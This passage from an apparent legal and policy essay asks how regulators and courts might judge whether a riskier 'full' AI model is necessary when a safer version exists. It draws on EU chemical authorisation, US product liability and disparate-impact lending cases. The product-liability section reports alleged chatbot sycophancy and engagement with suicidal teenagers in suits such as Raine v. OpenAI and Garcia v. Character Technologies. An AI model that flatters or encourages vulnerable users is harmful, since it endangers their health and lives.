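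In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court had not demanded certainty. The Commission may authorise a use if the remaining doubts are negligible and it has examined enough reliable evidence. It had not done so in this case, as its own conditions showed. It had told customers to use the pigments only where necessary, which REACH already required. It had also asked them for evidence about alternatives after the authorisation, although it needed that evidence to decide whether to grant one.

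A developer could easily do the same thing by releasing the full version "only for tasks that need it", leaving customers to judge which tasks those are, and promising to study the question later. Under the courts' reasoning, such a condition would not show that the full version was necessary for any task.

#### What the courts held about loss of performance

The Commission also argued that it had never had any doubt. It knew that alternatives were on the market, but they did not perform as well as the lead pigments, and it had decided to accept no loss of performance. It considered this threshold to be within its discretion.

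The Court of Justice of the European Union did not accept that account, because the Commission's decision showed persistent doubt. It added that a threshold of zero, allowing no loss of performance, would have made the decision unlawful in any case. REACH is meant to get companies to replace the most dangerous substances. Requiring that a replacement never perform worse would add a condition that is not in the regulation and would probably prevent replacement altogether.

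It would also be hard on companies that had already invested in safer products. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the first judgment partly because it rewarded those companies. If a competitor can keep selling the old pigment whenever it is slightly brighter, companies have little reason to develop a safer one.

The judges did not say how large a loss of performance is acceptable. The European Commission gave a partial answer in *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022* (2022), which refused the authorisation. Under the decision, an alternative is technically feasible if it provides the performance "necessary for the use applied for". An applicant can rule out an alternative that falls short by showing that neither the applicant nor its customers could make up for the loss with reasonable extra effort. The company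 had not cleared up the doubts about alternatives, and paint makers in some member states had switched decades earlier, so the Commission refused without weighing the pigments' benefits against their risks.

An alternative may also work for other companies but not for the one seeking authorisation. The General Court held that the company may still get an authorisation if the benefits outweigh the risks and it submits a *substitution plan*, a commitment to switch by a timetable. This could suit an AI developer that can't yet match a rival's precise filter. The developer could sell the full version for a limited period, with a deadline for having a comparable filter of its own.

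#### The pigments stayed on sale

The company won nothing in court, but it kept selling for years because it had applied in time and REACH allowed it to continue until the Commission made a valid decision. Immediate annulment would have removed the cap on tonnage, so the Court of Justice left the annulled authorisation in force until the Commission replaced it. The Commission refused authorisation almost seven years after the original deadline of May 2015.

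Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 12 weeks. If a developer may sell the full version of a model while people argue over whether a less harmful version would do, it doesn't need to win the argument, because the model will be obsolete before anyone decides. A necessity test for AI would have to settle the question before release or keep the full version off the market until it is settled.

The case also changed the Commission's practice less than Sweden might have hoped. The environmental law group ClientEarth complained in *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) that the Commission had "decided nonetheless to stand its ground" after losing the appeal. In April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled another authorisation, for chromium trioxide (Agence Europe, *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*). The Commission still grants authorisations for that substance, most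 recently a partial one to a French company in April 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

### Essential use

Under an ordinary necessity test, applicants usually don't have to justify their purpose. For example, someone who wants bright yellow cranes does not have to explain why they should be that color. The EU's *essential use* concept does require this justification, which makes it the strictest form of the test.

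The idea of an "essential use" comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1992 its members agreed to exempt a use of a banned chemical only if society needed it and there was no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, until manufacturers had developed replacements. In April 2024 the European Commission published general criteria for essential uses of the most harmful chemicals. The use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and it must have no acceptable alternative. An alternative can be acceptable even if it performs less well, as long as society can accept its performance. The criteria don't change any law until legislators write them into particular regulations.

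If the customers in the worked example used the model to write advertisements, the full version would fail the first criterion of this test, even if no safer version existed. If they ran a hospital's emergency line, the full version would meet the first criterion but might fail the second.

That is too strict for most AI models, which cause far less harm than the worst chemicals. It also suits a product with one use better than a product with millions of uses. But the concept could work for the riskiest abilities. A developer might give virologists a model without biology filters because vaccine research is essential and the filtered version can't do it, while everyone else gets the filtered one. Anthropic's separate access programme for professional biologists is fairly close to this.

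### Two readings of the worked example

Whether the full version in the worked example is necessary depends on what the alternative has to achieve.

Under the "equally effective" test, the safer version must score at least as high as the full version. The safer version fails because it scores 78.5% and the full version scores 80.0%, so the full version counts as necessary.

The safer version serves the purpose if it scores at least as high as the job requires. The customers' contracts require 75% and the safer version scores 78.5%, so it passes and the full version is unnecessary.

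The first reading is the Commission's threshold of zero, and the same objection applies. Nearly every safeguard reduces performance at least slightly, if only because it occasionally blocks a harmless request, so the test would hardly ever favor a safer version. Even a version that prevented all four incidents would fail if it scored 79.9%.

The burden of proof can soften this result. With 2,000 separate tasks per version, the safer version failed the non-inferiority test because nobody had shown that its loss was small. Under REACH, the same data would count against the full version, because the company has to show that no alternative is equally good, and the safer version might be. This helps the safer version only until a larger test, like the one with 8,000 tasks, shows that it is worse.

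The second reading also has a weakness, because it ignores differences in performance above the minimum. Versions that solved 75.1% and 79.9% of the tasks would both pass, although customers would notice the difference.

The Commission's 2022 formula helps with cases in between. Suppose a customer needs the results that the full version gives, and sends the model 10,000 tasks a month. The safer version fails on 150 more of them. If an employee can fix each failure in 20 minutes, the extra work is 50 hours a month. A large bank could reasonably be asked to accept that, so it would get the safer version, but a two-person firm could not and would have a case for the full one.

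REACH also requires an alternative to be economically feasible. Whether a company can absorb a 3% fall in revenue depends on its costs. If its revenue is $1bn a year and its costs are $980m with either version, switching to the safer one turns a $20m profit into a $10m loss. The company would then have a serious argument that the safer version is not feasible, although part of its profit would come from harm that other people suffer.

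A necessity test can also reach a different result from a comparison of costs and benefits. The safer version costs the company $30m and avoids $24m of harm, so the comparison would favor the full version. Under REACH's approach in 2022, the regulator would refuse the full version once it found that a suitable alternative existed, without making that comparison. People who trust the $24m estimate will see the refusal as wasteful, while those who think the harm is badly underestimated, as it may well be for rare and severe incidents, will see it as a useful precaution.

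### How to define the purpose and win

The measurements are the same under both readings and only the purpose differs, so whoever chooses the purpose can usually determine the result.

| Purpose | Safer version (78.5%, $970m, 1 incident) | Is the full version necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the 75% of tasks that contracts require | Passes | No |
| Solve as many tasks as possible | Fails | Yes |
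| Solve at least 79% | Fails | Yes |
| Earn $1,000m a year | Fails | Yes |
| Solve 75% with no more than two serious incidents a year | Passes | No, and it fails the purpose itself |

A developer that wanted to win would probably start with the second row. "Our purpose is to offer the most capable model we can" sounds reasonable, but it rules out every safer version that is less capable in any way. It has the same form as Brazil's aim of reducing risk to the maximum extent possible, and every alternative that the European Communities proposed failed against that aim.

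A long list of requirements can have the same effect. The lead pigments had to be bright, opaque, durable and resistant to heat, so a substitute could fail by being slightly worse in any one of these. A developer could list coding, mathematics, speed and a dozen languages, and require the safer version to match the full version on each.

The developer may also control the standard that looks most objective, because it drafts the contracts. It could promise customers 79% next year, which would put the safer version in breach, and then say it had no choice. Or it could decline to build a safer version and truthfully report that none was available. REACH makes this harder by requiring applicants to analyse the alternatives, including any research they are doing on them, and by letting competitors and customers submit their own evidence.

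Critics of the full version can also skew the test by setting the purpose too low. If the purpose is "to help people write computer code", models from several years ago would do, and no developer could justify releasing anything better that carried more risk. Even the 75% may understate what customers need, because a contract usually sets the level below which the customer can complain, which may be much lower than the level the customer is counting on. Customers are also willing to pay $30m more for the full version, so its extra performance is presumably worth something to them. Their willingness to pay doesn't show that the extra performance is necessary, since the price leaves out most of the $24m in harm to others, but it is a reason to ask them what they would do without the full version.

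The trade cases suggest that one way to check a developer's stated purpose is to compare it with what the developer does. Korea said that it wanted to eliminate fraud, but had not adopted a measure that would do so. A developer that says its customers can't accept a loss of 1.5 points should not be routing the same customers to a cheaper, weaker model at busy times. If it does, and few of them complain or leave, they can evidently accept the loss.

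Who sets the purpose and when they set it matter, as they do with a margin. The company and its customers agreed on the 75% when neither was trying to win an argument about safety. If a general-purpose model has no such contract, someone other than the developer would have to ask the main groups of users what they need the model to do, and record their answers before the test results come in.

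## Product liability and the safer design that was not used

Under REACH, regulators consider whether a suitable alternative exists before they let a company sell a dangerous chemical. In a product liability suit, a judge or jury considers much the same question after someone has been hurt, deciding whether the maker should have sold a safer design. American courts decide this partly by comparing costs and benefits.

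### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The tanker's propeller had made a hole in it. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew about the leak, because the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

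B < P × L

The harbour was crowded and busy with wartime traffic, so Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours.

To compare two versions of a model, a court would count only the harm that the safer one prevents. In the worked example, the safer version prevents three incidents, which avoids $24m of harm, and the burden is the $30m of lost revenue. Because the burden is larger, the company did not breach its duty by selling the full version. The victims of the four incidents would bear their own losses, which total $32m a year.

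That result is fragile because the two sides are equal when an incident costs $30m ÷ 3 = $10m, and a court that put the cost slightly higher would find a breach. The burden is also open to argument, because revenue that a company loses isn't always a loss to society. It is a loss to society if customers pay less because the model does less for them, but if they switch to a rival, the rival gains most of what the company loses.

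| Assumption | Burden | Harm avoided | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $30m | $24m | No |
| Each incident costs $12m | $30m | $36m | Yes |
| $20m of the lost revenue goes to an equally good rival that is no riskier than the safer version | $10m | $24m | Yes |

The revenue figure can also be too low, because it leaves out the loss to customers who would have paid more than the price for the extra performance. A court would need evidence about why sales fell, which the company has and the victims don't.

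### A reasonable alternative design

For products, many American courts use a more specific rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person has to prove this but doesn't need a prototype. An expert's evidence that the alternative was practical when the product went on sale can be enough.

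Courts then weigh the two designs against each other. The factors include:

- how likely and how serious the harm was, and what warnings came with the product
- what the alternative would have cost to make, and so its effect on the price
- what it would have done to the product's usefulness, lifespan and appearance
- whether it would have brought new dangers of its own
- how much it would have narrowed the choice open to buyers

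Under the official commentary, a maker can't defend a design by saying that liability would reduce its earnings. The company in the worked example would therefore have to present its $30m as a loss to its customers. It could do this by showing what they lose when the safer version fails on 150 more tasks in every 10,000. If it could account for only $10m that way, it would probably lose the case.

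Courts can excuse a less safe design when buyers chose the product for what that design offers. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), people injured in a Volkswagen van argued that an ordinary car would have protected them better. The court refused to compare the two because the van's short front gave it so much room inside. A developer could similarly argue that a highly capable model is a different kind of product from a cautious one. That argument seems weaker for AI, because people riding in a van know what kind of vehicle it is, but patients whose clinic records are stolen don't know which model the thief used.

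A developer may also object that a model has no separate part to replace. More safety training can change its answers to all sorts of questions, so an expert who proposes a different training method can't easily say what else that method would have changed. This is a serious objection to a hypothetical design, but a weak one if the developer built the safer version and has the test results.

### *Barker v. Lull* and the burden of proof

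California makes design defects easier for claimants to prove. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling lumber had injured a man operating a loader on sloping ground, and he argued that the loader should have had features such as stabilising legs. The California Supreme Court held that a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the evidence about the design.

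Suppose experts agree only that an incident in the worked example costs between $6m and $14m, and that the full $30m counts. The injured person loses under section 2(b) because nobody has shown that an incident costs more than $10m, but wins under *Barker* because the company can't show that it costs less.

The consumer-expectation test does not require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, but the same court later limited it to cases jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors may well feel they know what a homework helper should do when a 16-year-old mentions suicide, but they are unlikely to have a view on how many jailbreaks a filter should stop.

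### Whether a chatbot is a product

These rules apply only to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as "tangible personal property" (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The defendants had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but Conway said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported.

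She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to safety training, because a safer version of a model differs from the full one mainly in what it says. A developer could argue that a claim about flattery is a claim about expression. The family could answer that choosing the training that produced the flattery was as much a design decision as choosing the shape of a fuel tank.

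Conway's ruling was also an early one by a trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The parties settled (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Whether a chatbot can be a product is still in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product.

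### An earlier rule as the safer design

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, have come closest to pleading that OpenAI's own earlier design was the safer one. The alternative in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, is a stricter rule for the chatbot's behaviour. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". It also alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

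If the allegations are right, OpenAI would struggle to call the old rule impractical, since the company had used it for about a year and a half. The family would have a harder time showing that the rule was safer overall. A flat refusal prevents the chatbot from giving dangerous help, but it may also turn away someone who would have accepted encouragement to call a doctor. A jury might find a third design more convincing, such as one that stops discussing methods but keeps directing the user to sources of help.

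The family must also prove that the design caused the death. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the second change. That fits the family's account, but it would also fit distress that was growing for other reasons. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The especially flattering GPT-4o update can't have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

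Other suits blame a particular version of a model. The parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their claim implies that the model before the upgrade was safer. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit in which a North Carolina couple accuse Google of putting a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops.

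### Where the cases stand in late 2026

No jury appears to have given a verdict on a chatbot's design yet. In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one coordinated proceeding. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the suits, including any further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a judge took over the group. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He decided only whether that suit should wait for the state cases.

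Far more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October alone, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They don't have to identify a safer design to prove this, so it may be easier to prove than a design defect. A developer can also avoid this liability more cheaply, by keeping the full version and advertising it more honestly.

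Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and its chief executive partly blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In December it chose a buyer for the app, with a bid worth over $32m, and sold Disney a licence and some other assets for $20m, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company will generally have to seek payment from the sale money and any insurance, while the app continues under a new owner. State regulators have objected to the sale, according to The News International's 2026 report on the auction.

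### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, so European courts won't have to decide that question. Its preamble specifically includes AI systems and software used over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modifies them, including through an update.

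Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that the maker was careless or that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one is already on the market or comes out later. So a claimant couldn't prove a defect just by showing that the safer version had one incident a year and the full version had four.

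The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the defect in any of three situations:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court has ordered it to
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption triggered by refusing to disclose evidence could matter most for AI developers. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over its internal comparison of the two versions, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that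 its model was defective.

The directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damaged property or lost data that they didn't use professionally. If criminals used the full version to break into a clinic, the clinic could not claim under the directive, and its patients could not claim for loss of privacy alone.

### What liability can't do well

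Courts decide product liability cases long after a model is released. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and by August OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its default model, well before any court could decide whether GPT-4o's design was defective. The prospect of damages can still influence a developer at release, but only if it expects to pay for most of the harm. Suppose each incident in the worked example costs $12m and half the victims recover their losses. Switching to the safer version would prevent $36m of harm but save the company only $18m in damages, which is less than the $30m it would give up, so it would keep selling the full version. The incentive to prevent a catastrophe is weaker still, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the harm. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster.

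A court also needs an identifiable victim whose injury the safer version would probably have prevented. In the worked example, the safer version prevents three out of four incidents, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented any given victim's injury. If it prevented only one in four, the chance would be 25%. American courts generally require more than 50%, so all four victims could lose their cases even though the company's choice caused one extra incident every year. Harms spread thinly over millions of users, such as slightly worse judgement after months of flattery, may never lead to a successful suit.

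The third problem is that testing a safer version can leave a company worse off. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a fatal fire in a Ford Pinto, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests and the low price of the fixes it had put off. The jury awarded $125m in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5m. The economist Kip Viscusi later found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if they had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it not to build the safer version, or at least not to record how the two versions compare.

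The law only partly protects companies from having a safer design used as evidence against them. Federal courts don't let claimants use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise delay improvements. California allows such evidence in strict liability cases, so the jury in *Raine* may hear about GPT-5. Neither rule covers a safer version that a company tested and shelved before the injury.

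Avoiding tests is still a poor defence. The families suing OpenAI allege that it released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and a plaintiff's expert can propose an alternative that the company never tried. A developer that tested the safer version and had good reasons to reject it can use the results in its favour, especially in California, where it must prove that the full version's benefits outweigh its risks. Test records are most likely to hurt a developer that found the safer version nearly as good and sold the full version anyway.

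## Lending models and the accuracy given up for fairness

Long before the chatbot suits, lenders and employers faced a similar question about simpler statistical models. A credit model predicts how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Suppose a lender's model rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, and another model would reject fewer Black applicants but predict repayment slightly less accurately. *Disparate-impact* law, which tests whether a practice that discriminates unintentionally is necessary, determines whether the lender has to switch. The federal government has spent the past year and a half trying to abolish this test.

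### The three steps

A lawsuit over disparate impact has three steps, and the burden of proof changes sides twice:

1. The person suing shows that the model has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group, such as Black applicants or women.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

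The usual measure at the first step is the *adverse impact ratio*:

Adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. Federal hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. A low ratio isn't illegal in itself, since most of these cases are decided at the second and third steps.

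The third step raises the same difficulty as the necessity tests described earlier, because the alternative usually performs slightly worse. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, compares the wordings that courts and agencies have used. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court case about hiring, but a few of them have said that this means comparable, not identical. The federal housing department rejected the phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the same interests. None of these courts or agencies set a numerical limit on how much worse the alternative could perform.

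Lenders have made up their own rules for how much accuracy to give up for fairness. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on unfair practices by algorithms, describes three common ones. A fairer model is acceptable if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, falls within the confidence interval for the current model's performance, or is still better than that of an earlier version of the lender's system.

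### Why there are usually many models to choose from

Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call *model multiplicity*. If each is wrong about 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, one might reject 300 Black applicants who would have repaid and the other only 200. Credit data contain many overlapping variables, so different combinations of them predict repayment about equally well. Even random choices during training can change who is rejected.

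*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) concludes that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. Black and colleagues argue that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if it could have found such an alternative with reasonable effort, so the law should require lenders to search for one. This would help plaintiffs, who must produce an alternative at the third step of a disparate-impact case but rarely have the lender's data.

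Some lenders already search thoroughly for fairer models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) is an interview study of people who do this work. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Others made much less effort, and several complained that regulators had never told them how to run the tests.

No search can cover every possible model, since 100 variables alone allow about 10³⁰ combinations, before any changes to training settings. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) identifies mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search, but it also gives evidence that these limits are "weak" in a formal sense, which makes them a poor excuse for not searching.

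They also find a legal problem with defining a less discriminatory alternative purely by numbers. Someone who already knows which past borrowers repaid can build a model that memorises those outcomes. It will be perfectly accurate on those records and may look fairer than the lender's model, but it will be useless for new applicants. A numerical definition therefore requires fresh data to test the alternative on, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts also need a standard of reasonableness.

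Two other papers help define a reasonable search. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) tried to turn the legal requirement into practical tools. For simple linear models, their method either finds a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's performance limits or proves that no such linear model exists. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a stopping rule for lenders that repeatedly retrain a model. The rule puts an upper limit on how much further searching would probably gain, so the lender can show a court that it searched hard enough.

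### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December it signed an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) appointing Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

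The monitor got access to the model and the data behind it, which is very unusual. It found no evidence that individual variables were stand-ins for race. However, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for investigating further. The monitor assumed that Upstart could justify its model at the second step and started looking for alternatives.

#### How the monitor built the alternatives

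The monitor used an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's own variables, and also varied the training settings. For each new model, it calculated the approval ratios and a prediction error. The error covered both defaults and early repayments, since investors earn less interest when a borrower repays early. The monitor ruled out any model that created a serious new disparity for another group.

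Two candidates stood out, and the monitor called them Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

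The public report omits the ratios to protect Upstart's confidential information, so outsiders can see how much accuracy each model would lose but not exactly how much fairer it would be.

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its direct revenue. The banks and investors would have borne the loss, and Upstart worried that they would take their money elsewhere. The profit estimates may be too low, though, because they were calculated as if Upstart's existing model were always right. If that model predicts that an applicant will default and Model 2 approves the loan, the calculation counts a likely loss even if the applicant would have repaid. In a separate check, Relman Colfax found that all three models predicted too many defaults.

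#### How much loss was too much

The monitor treated differences within the model's normal statistical uncertainty as acceptable. Upstart had tested its model on five portions of its data, and the monitor used the variation in error between them to calculate that the average error had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the test on similar data, the average would have a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the original figure and a 95% chance of landing within 20.

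Upstart had released its model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher. The monitor reasoned that the company must therefore consider such a result good enough for its business, and that a court might well agree. Model 2 fell within this 10-point band, but Model 4 fell only within the 20-point band, so the monitor would not have recommended it. Courts have accepted similar reasoning in hiring, where employers may treat applicants whose test scores fall within the same band as equal.

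The monitor also tested whether small differences in error persist. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five portions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one quarter, and the monitor had used later loans, including those from early 2019, to choose which variables to drop from the alternative.

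Upstart rejected the uncertainty band. It compares two models by testing both on the same portions of data at least 15 times and measuring the difference between them each time. Upstart argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, so a reliably less accurate model is not an adequate replacement.

Upstart had the better statistical argument. Much of the variation the monitor measured is unrelated to which model is better, and testing both models on the same data removes most of it, as shared tasks did in the worked example. Accepting some bad luck is also different from accepting a model that is worse on average. For example, an investor may tolerate returns that go up and down by 10% but still object to losing 5% every year.

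But Upstart's method can show only that a difference is real, not that it matters, and with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. The monitor, Relman Colfax, was right that Upstart needed some tolerance for a lower score. Its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), points out that a lender optimises its current model for one measure, so fairer alternatives often score worse on it. A lender that insists on an equal score will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and its whole testing programme may be "window-dressing".

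The band was a poor way to set that tolerance because its width depends on how much testing the company does. The monitor estimated that using 15 portions of data instead of five would shrink the band from 10 points to about five, and Model 2 would then only just have passed. The worked example has the same problem. Suppose the company's previous model solved 76% of the tasks, and its two current versions score 80.0% and 78.5% regardless of how many tasks the company uses.

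| Rule for accepting the safer version | Lowest acceptable score | Result at 78.5% |
|---|---|---|
| At least equal to the full version | 80.0% | Fails |
| Within one point | 79.0% | Fails |
| Within two points | 78.0% | Passes |
| Within the 68% band, 500 tasks | 78.2% | Passes |
| Within the 68% band, 2,000 tasks | 79.1% | Fails |
| Better than the previous model | 76.0% | Passes |

Under the band rule, the safer version passes a small test but fails a large one. A non-inferiority trial has the opposite bias, but its fixed margin keeps the acceptable loss the same regardless of the amount of data.

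The parties might have done better to ask investors how large a fall in returns would make them leave. The monitor estimated that Model 2 would lower investors' annual return by 0.45 percentage points. The monitor also mentions another approach, which is to look at the losses a company already tolerates. If a lender lets its model's accuracy drop by 5% before rebuilding it, it can't easily reject a fairer model for being 5% less accurate.

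#### How it ended

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model the company no longer used. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to every future update.

The monitorship ended in March 2024, after three years, with the two sides still unable to agree on the band. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a better search for alternatives. It said that its own, stricter standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified this. The agreement gave nobody the authority to decide how much accuracy Upstart should give up, so the existing standard stayed in place.

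### The law in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) carried out the order for credit by removing the "effects test", which had been in the rules since 1977, and declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

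This was the main federal law behind the monitor's work, since the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover most personal loans. A federal regulator is now very unlikely to tell a company like Upstart to adopt Model 2. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued on 29 October to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

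People can still bring disparate impact claims under other laws. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB notes that its rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring these claims over housing. For hiring, Congress wrote the three steps into law in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can't repeal that law, but Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it is close to dropping the guidelines that help employers check their own hiring methods.

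Many states are moving in the other direction. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen attorneys general insist that disparate-impact law is still enforceable. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's own enforcement, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

New Jersey has gone furthest on the burden of proof, with a rule it adopted in December 2025. In a September 2026 suit to block the rule, the Mortgage Bankers Association says it requires a business accused of discrimination in housing or home lending to prove that no less discriminatory option would work (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to take race into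 account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on this argument when the association sued.

### What carries over to AI safety

The most useful idea for AI developers is to search among models that perform about equally well. OpenAI built many candidates for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It could have decided how much usefulness it was willing to give up, then picked the candidate within that limit that flattered users least. This would have added little expense because the candidates already existed. Such a search works for the later stages of training and for filters, which developers can adjust many times. It works less well for the initial training of a large model, which no developer can afford to repeat a thousand times.

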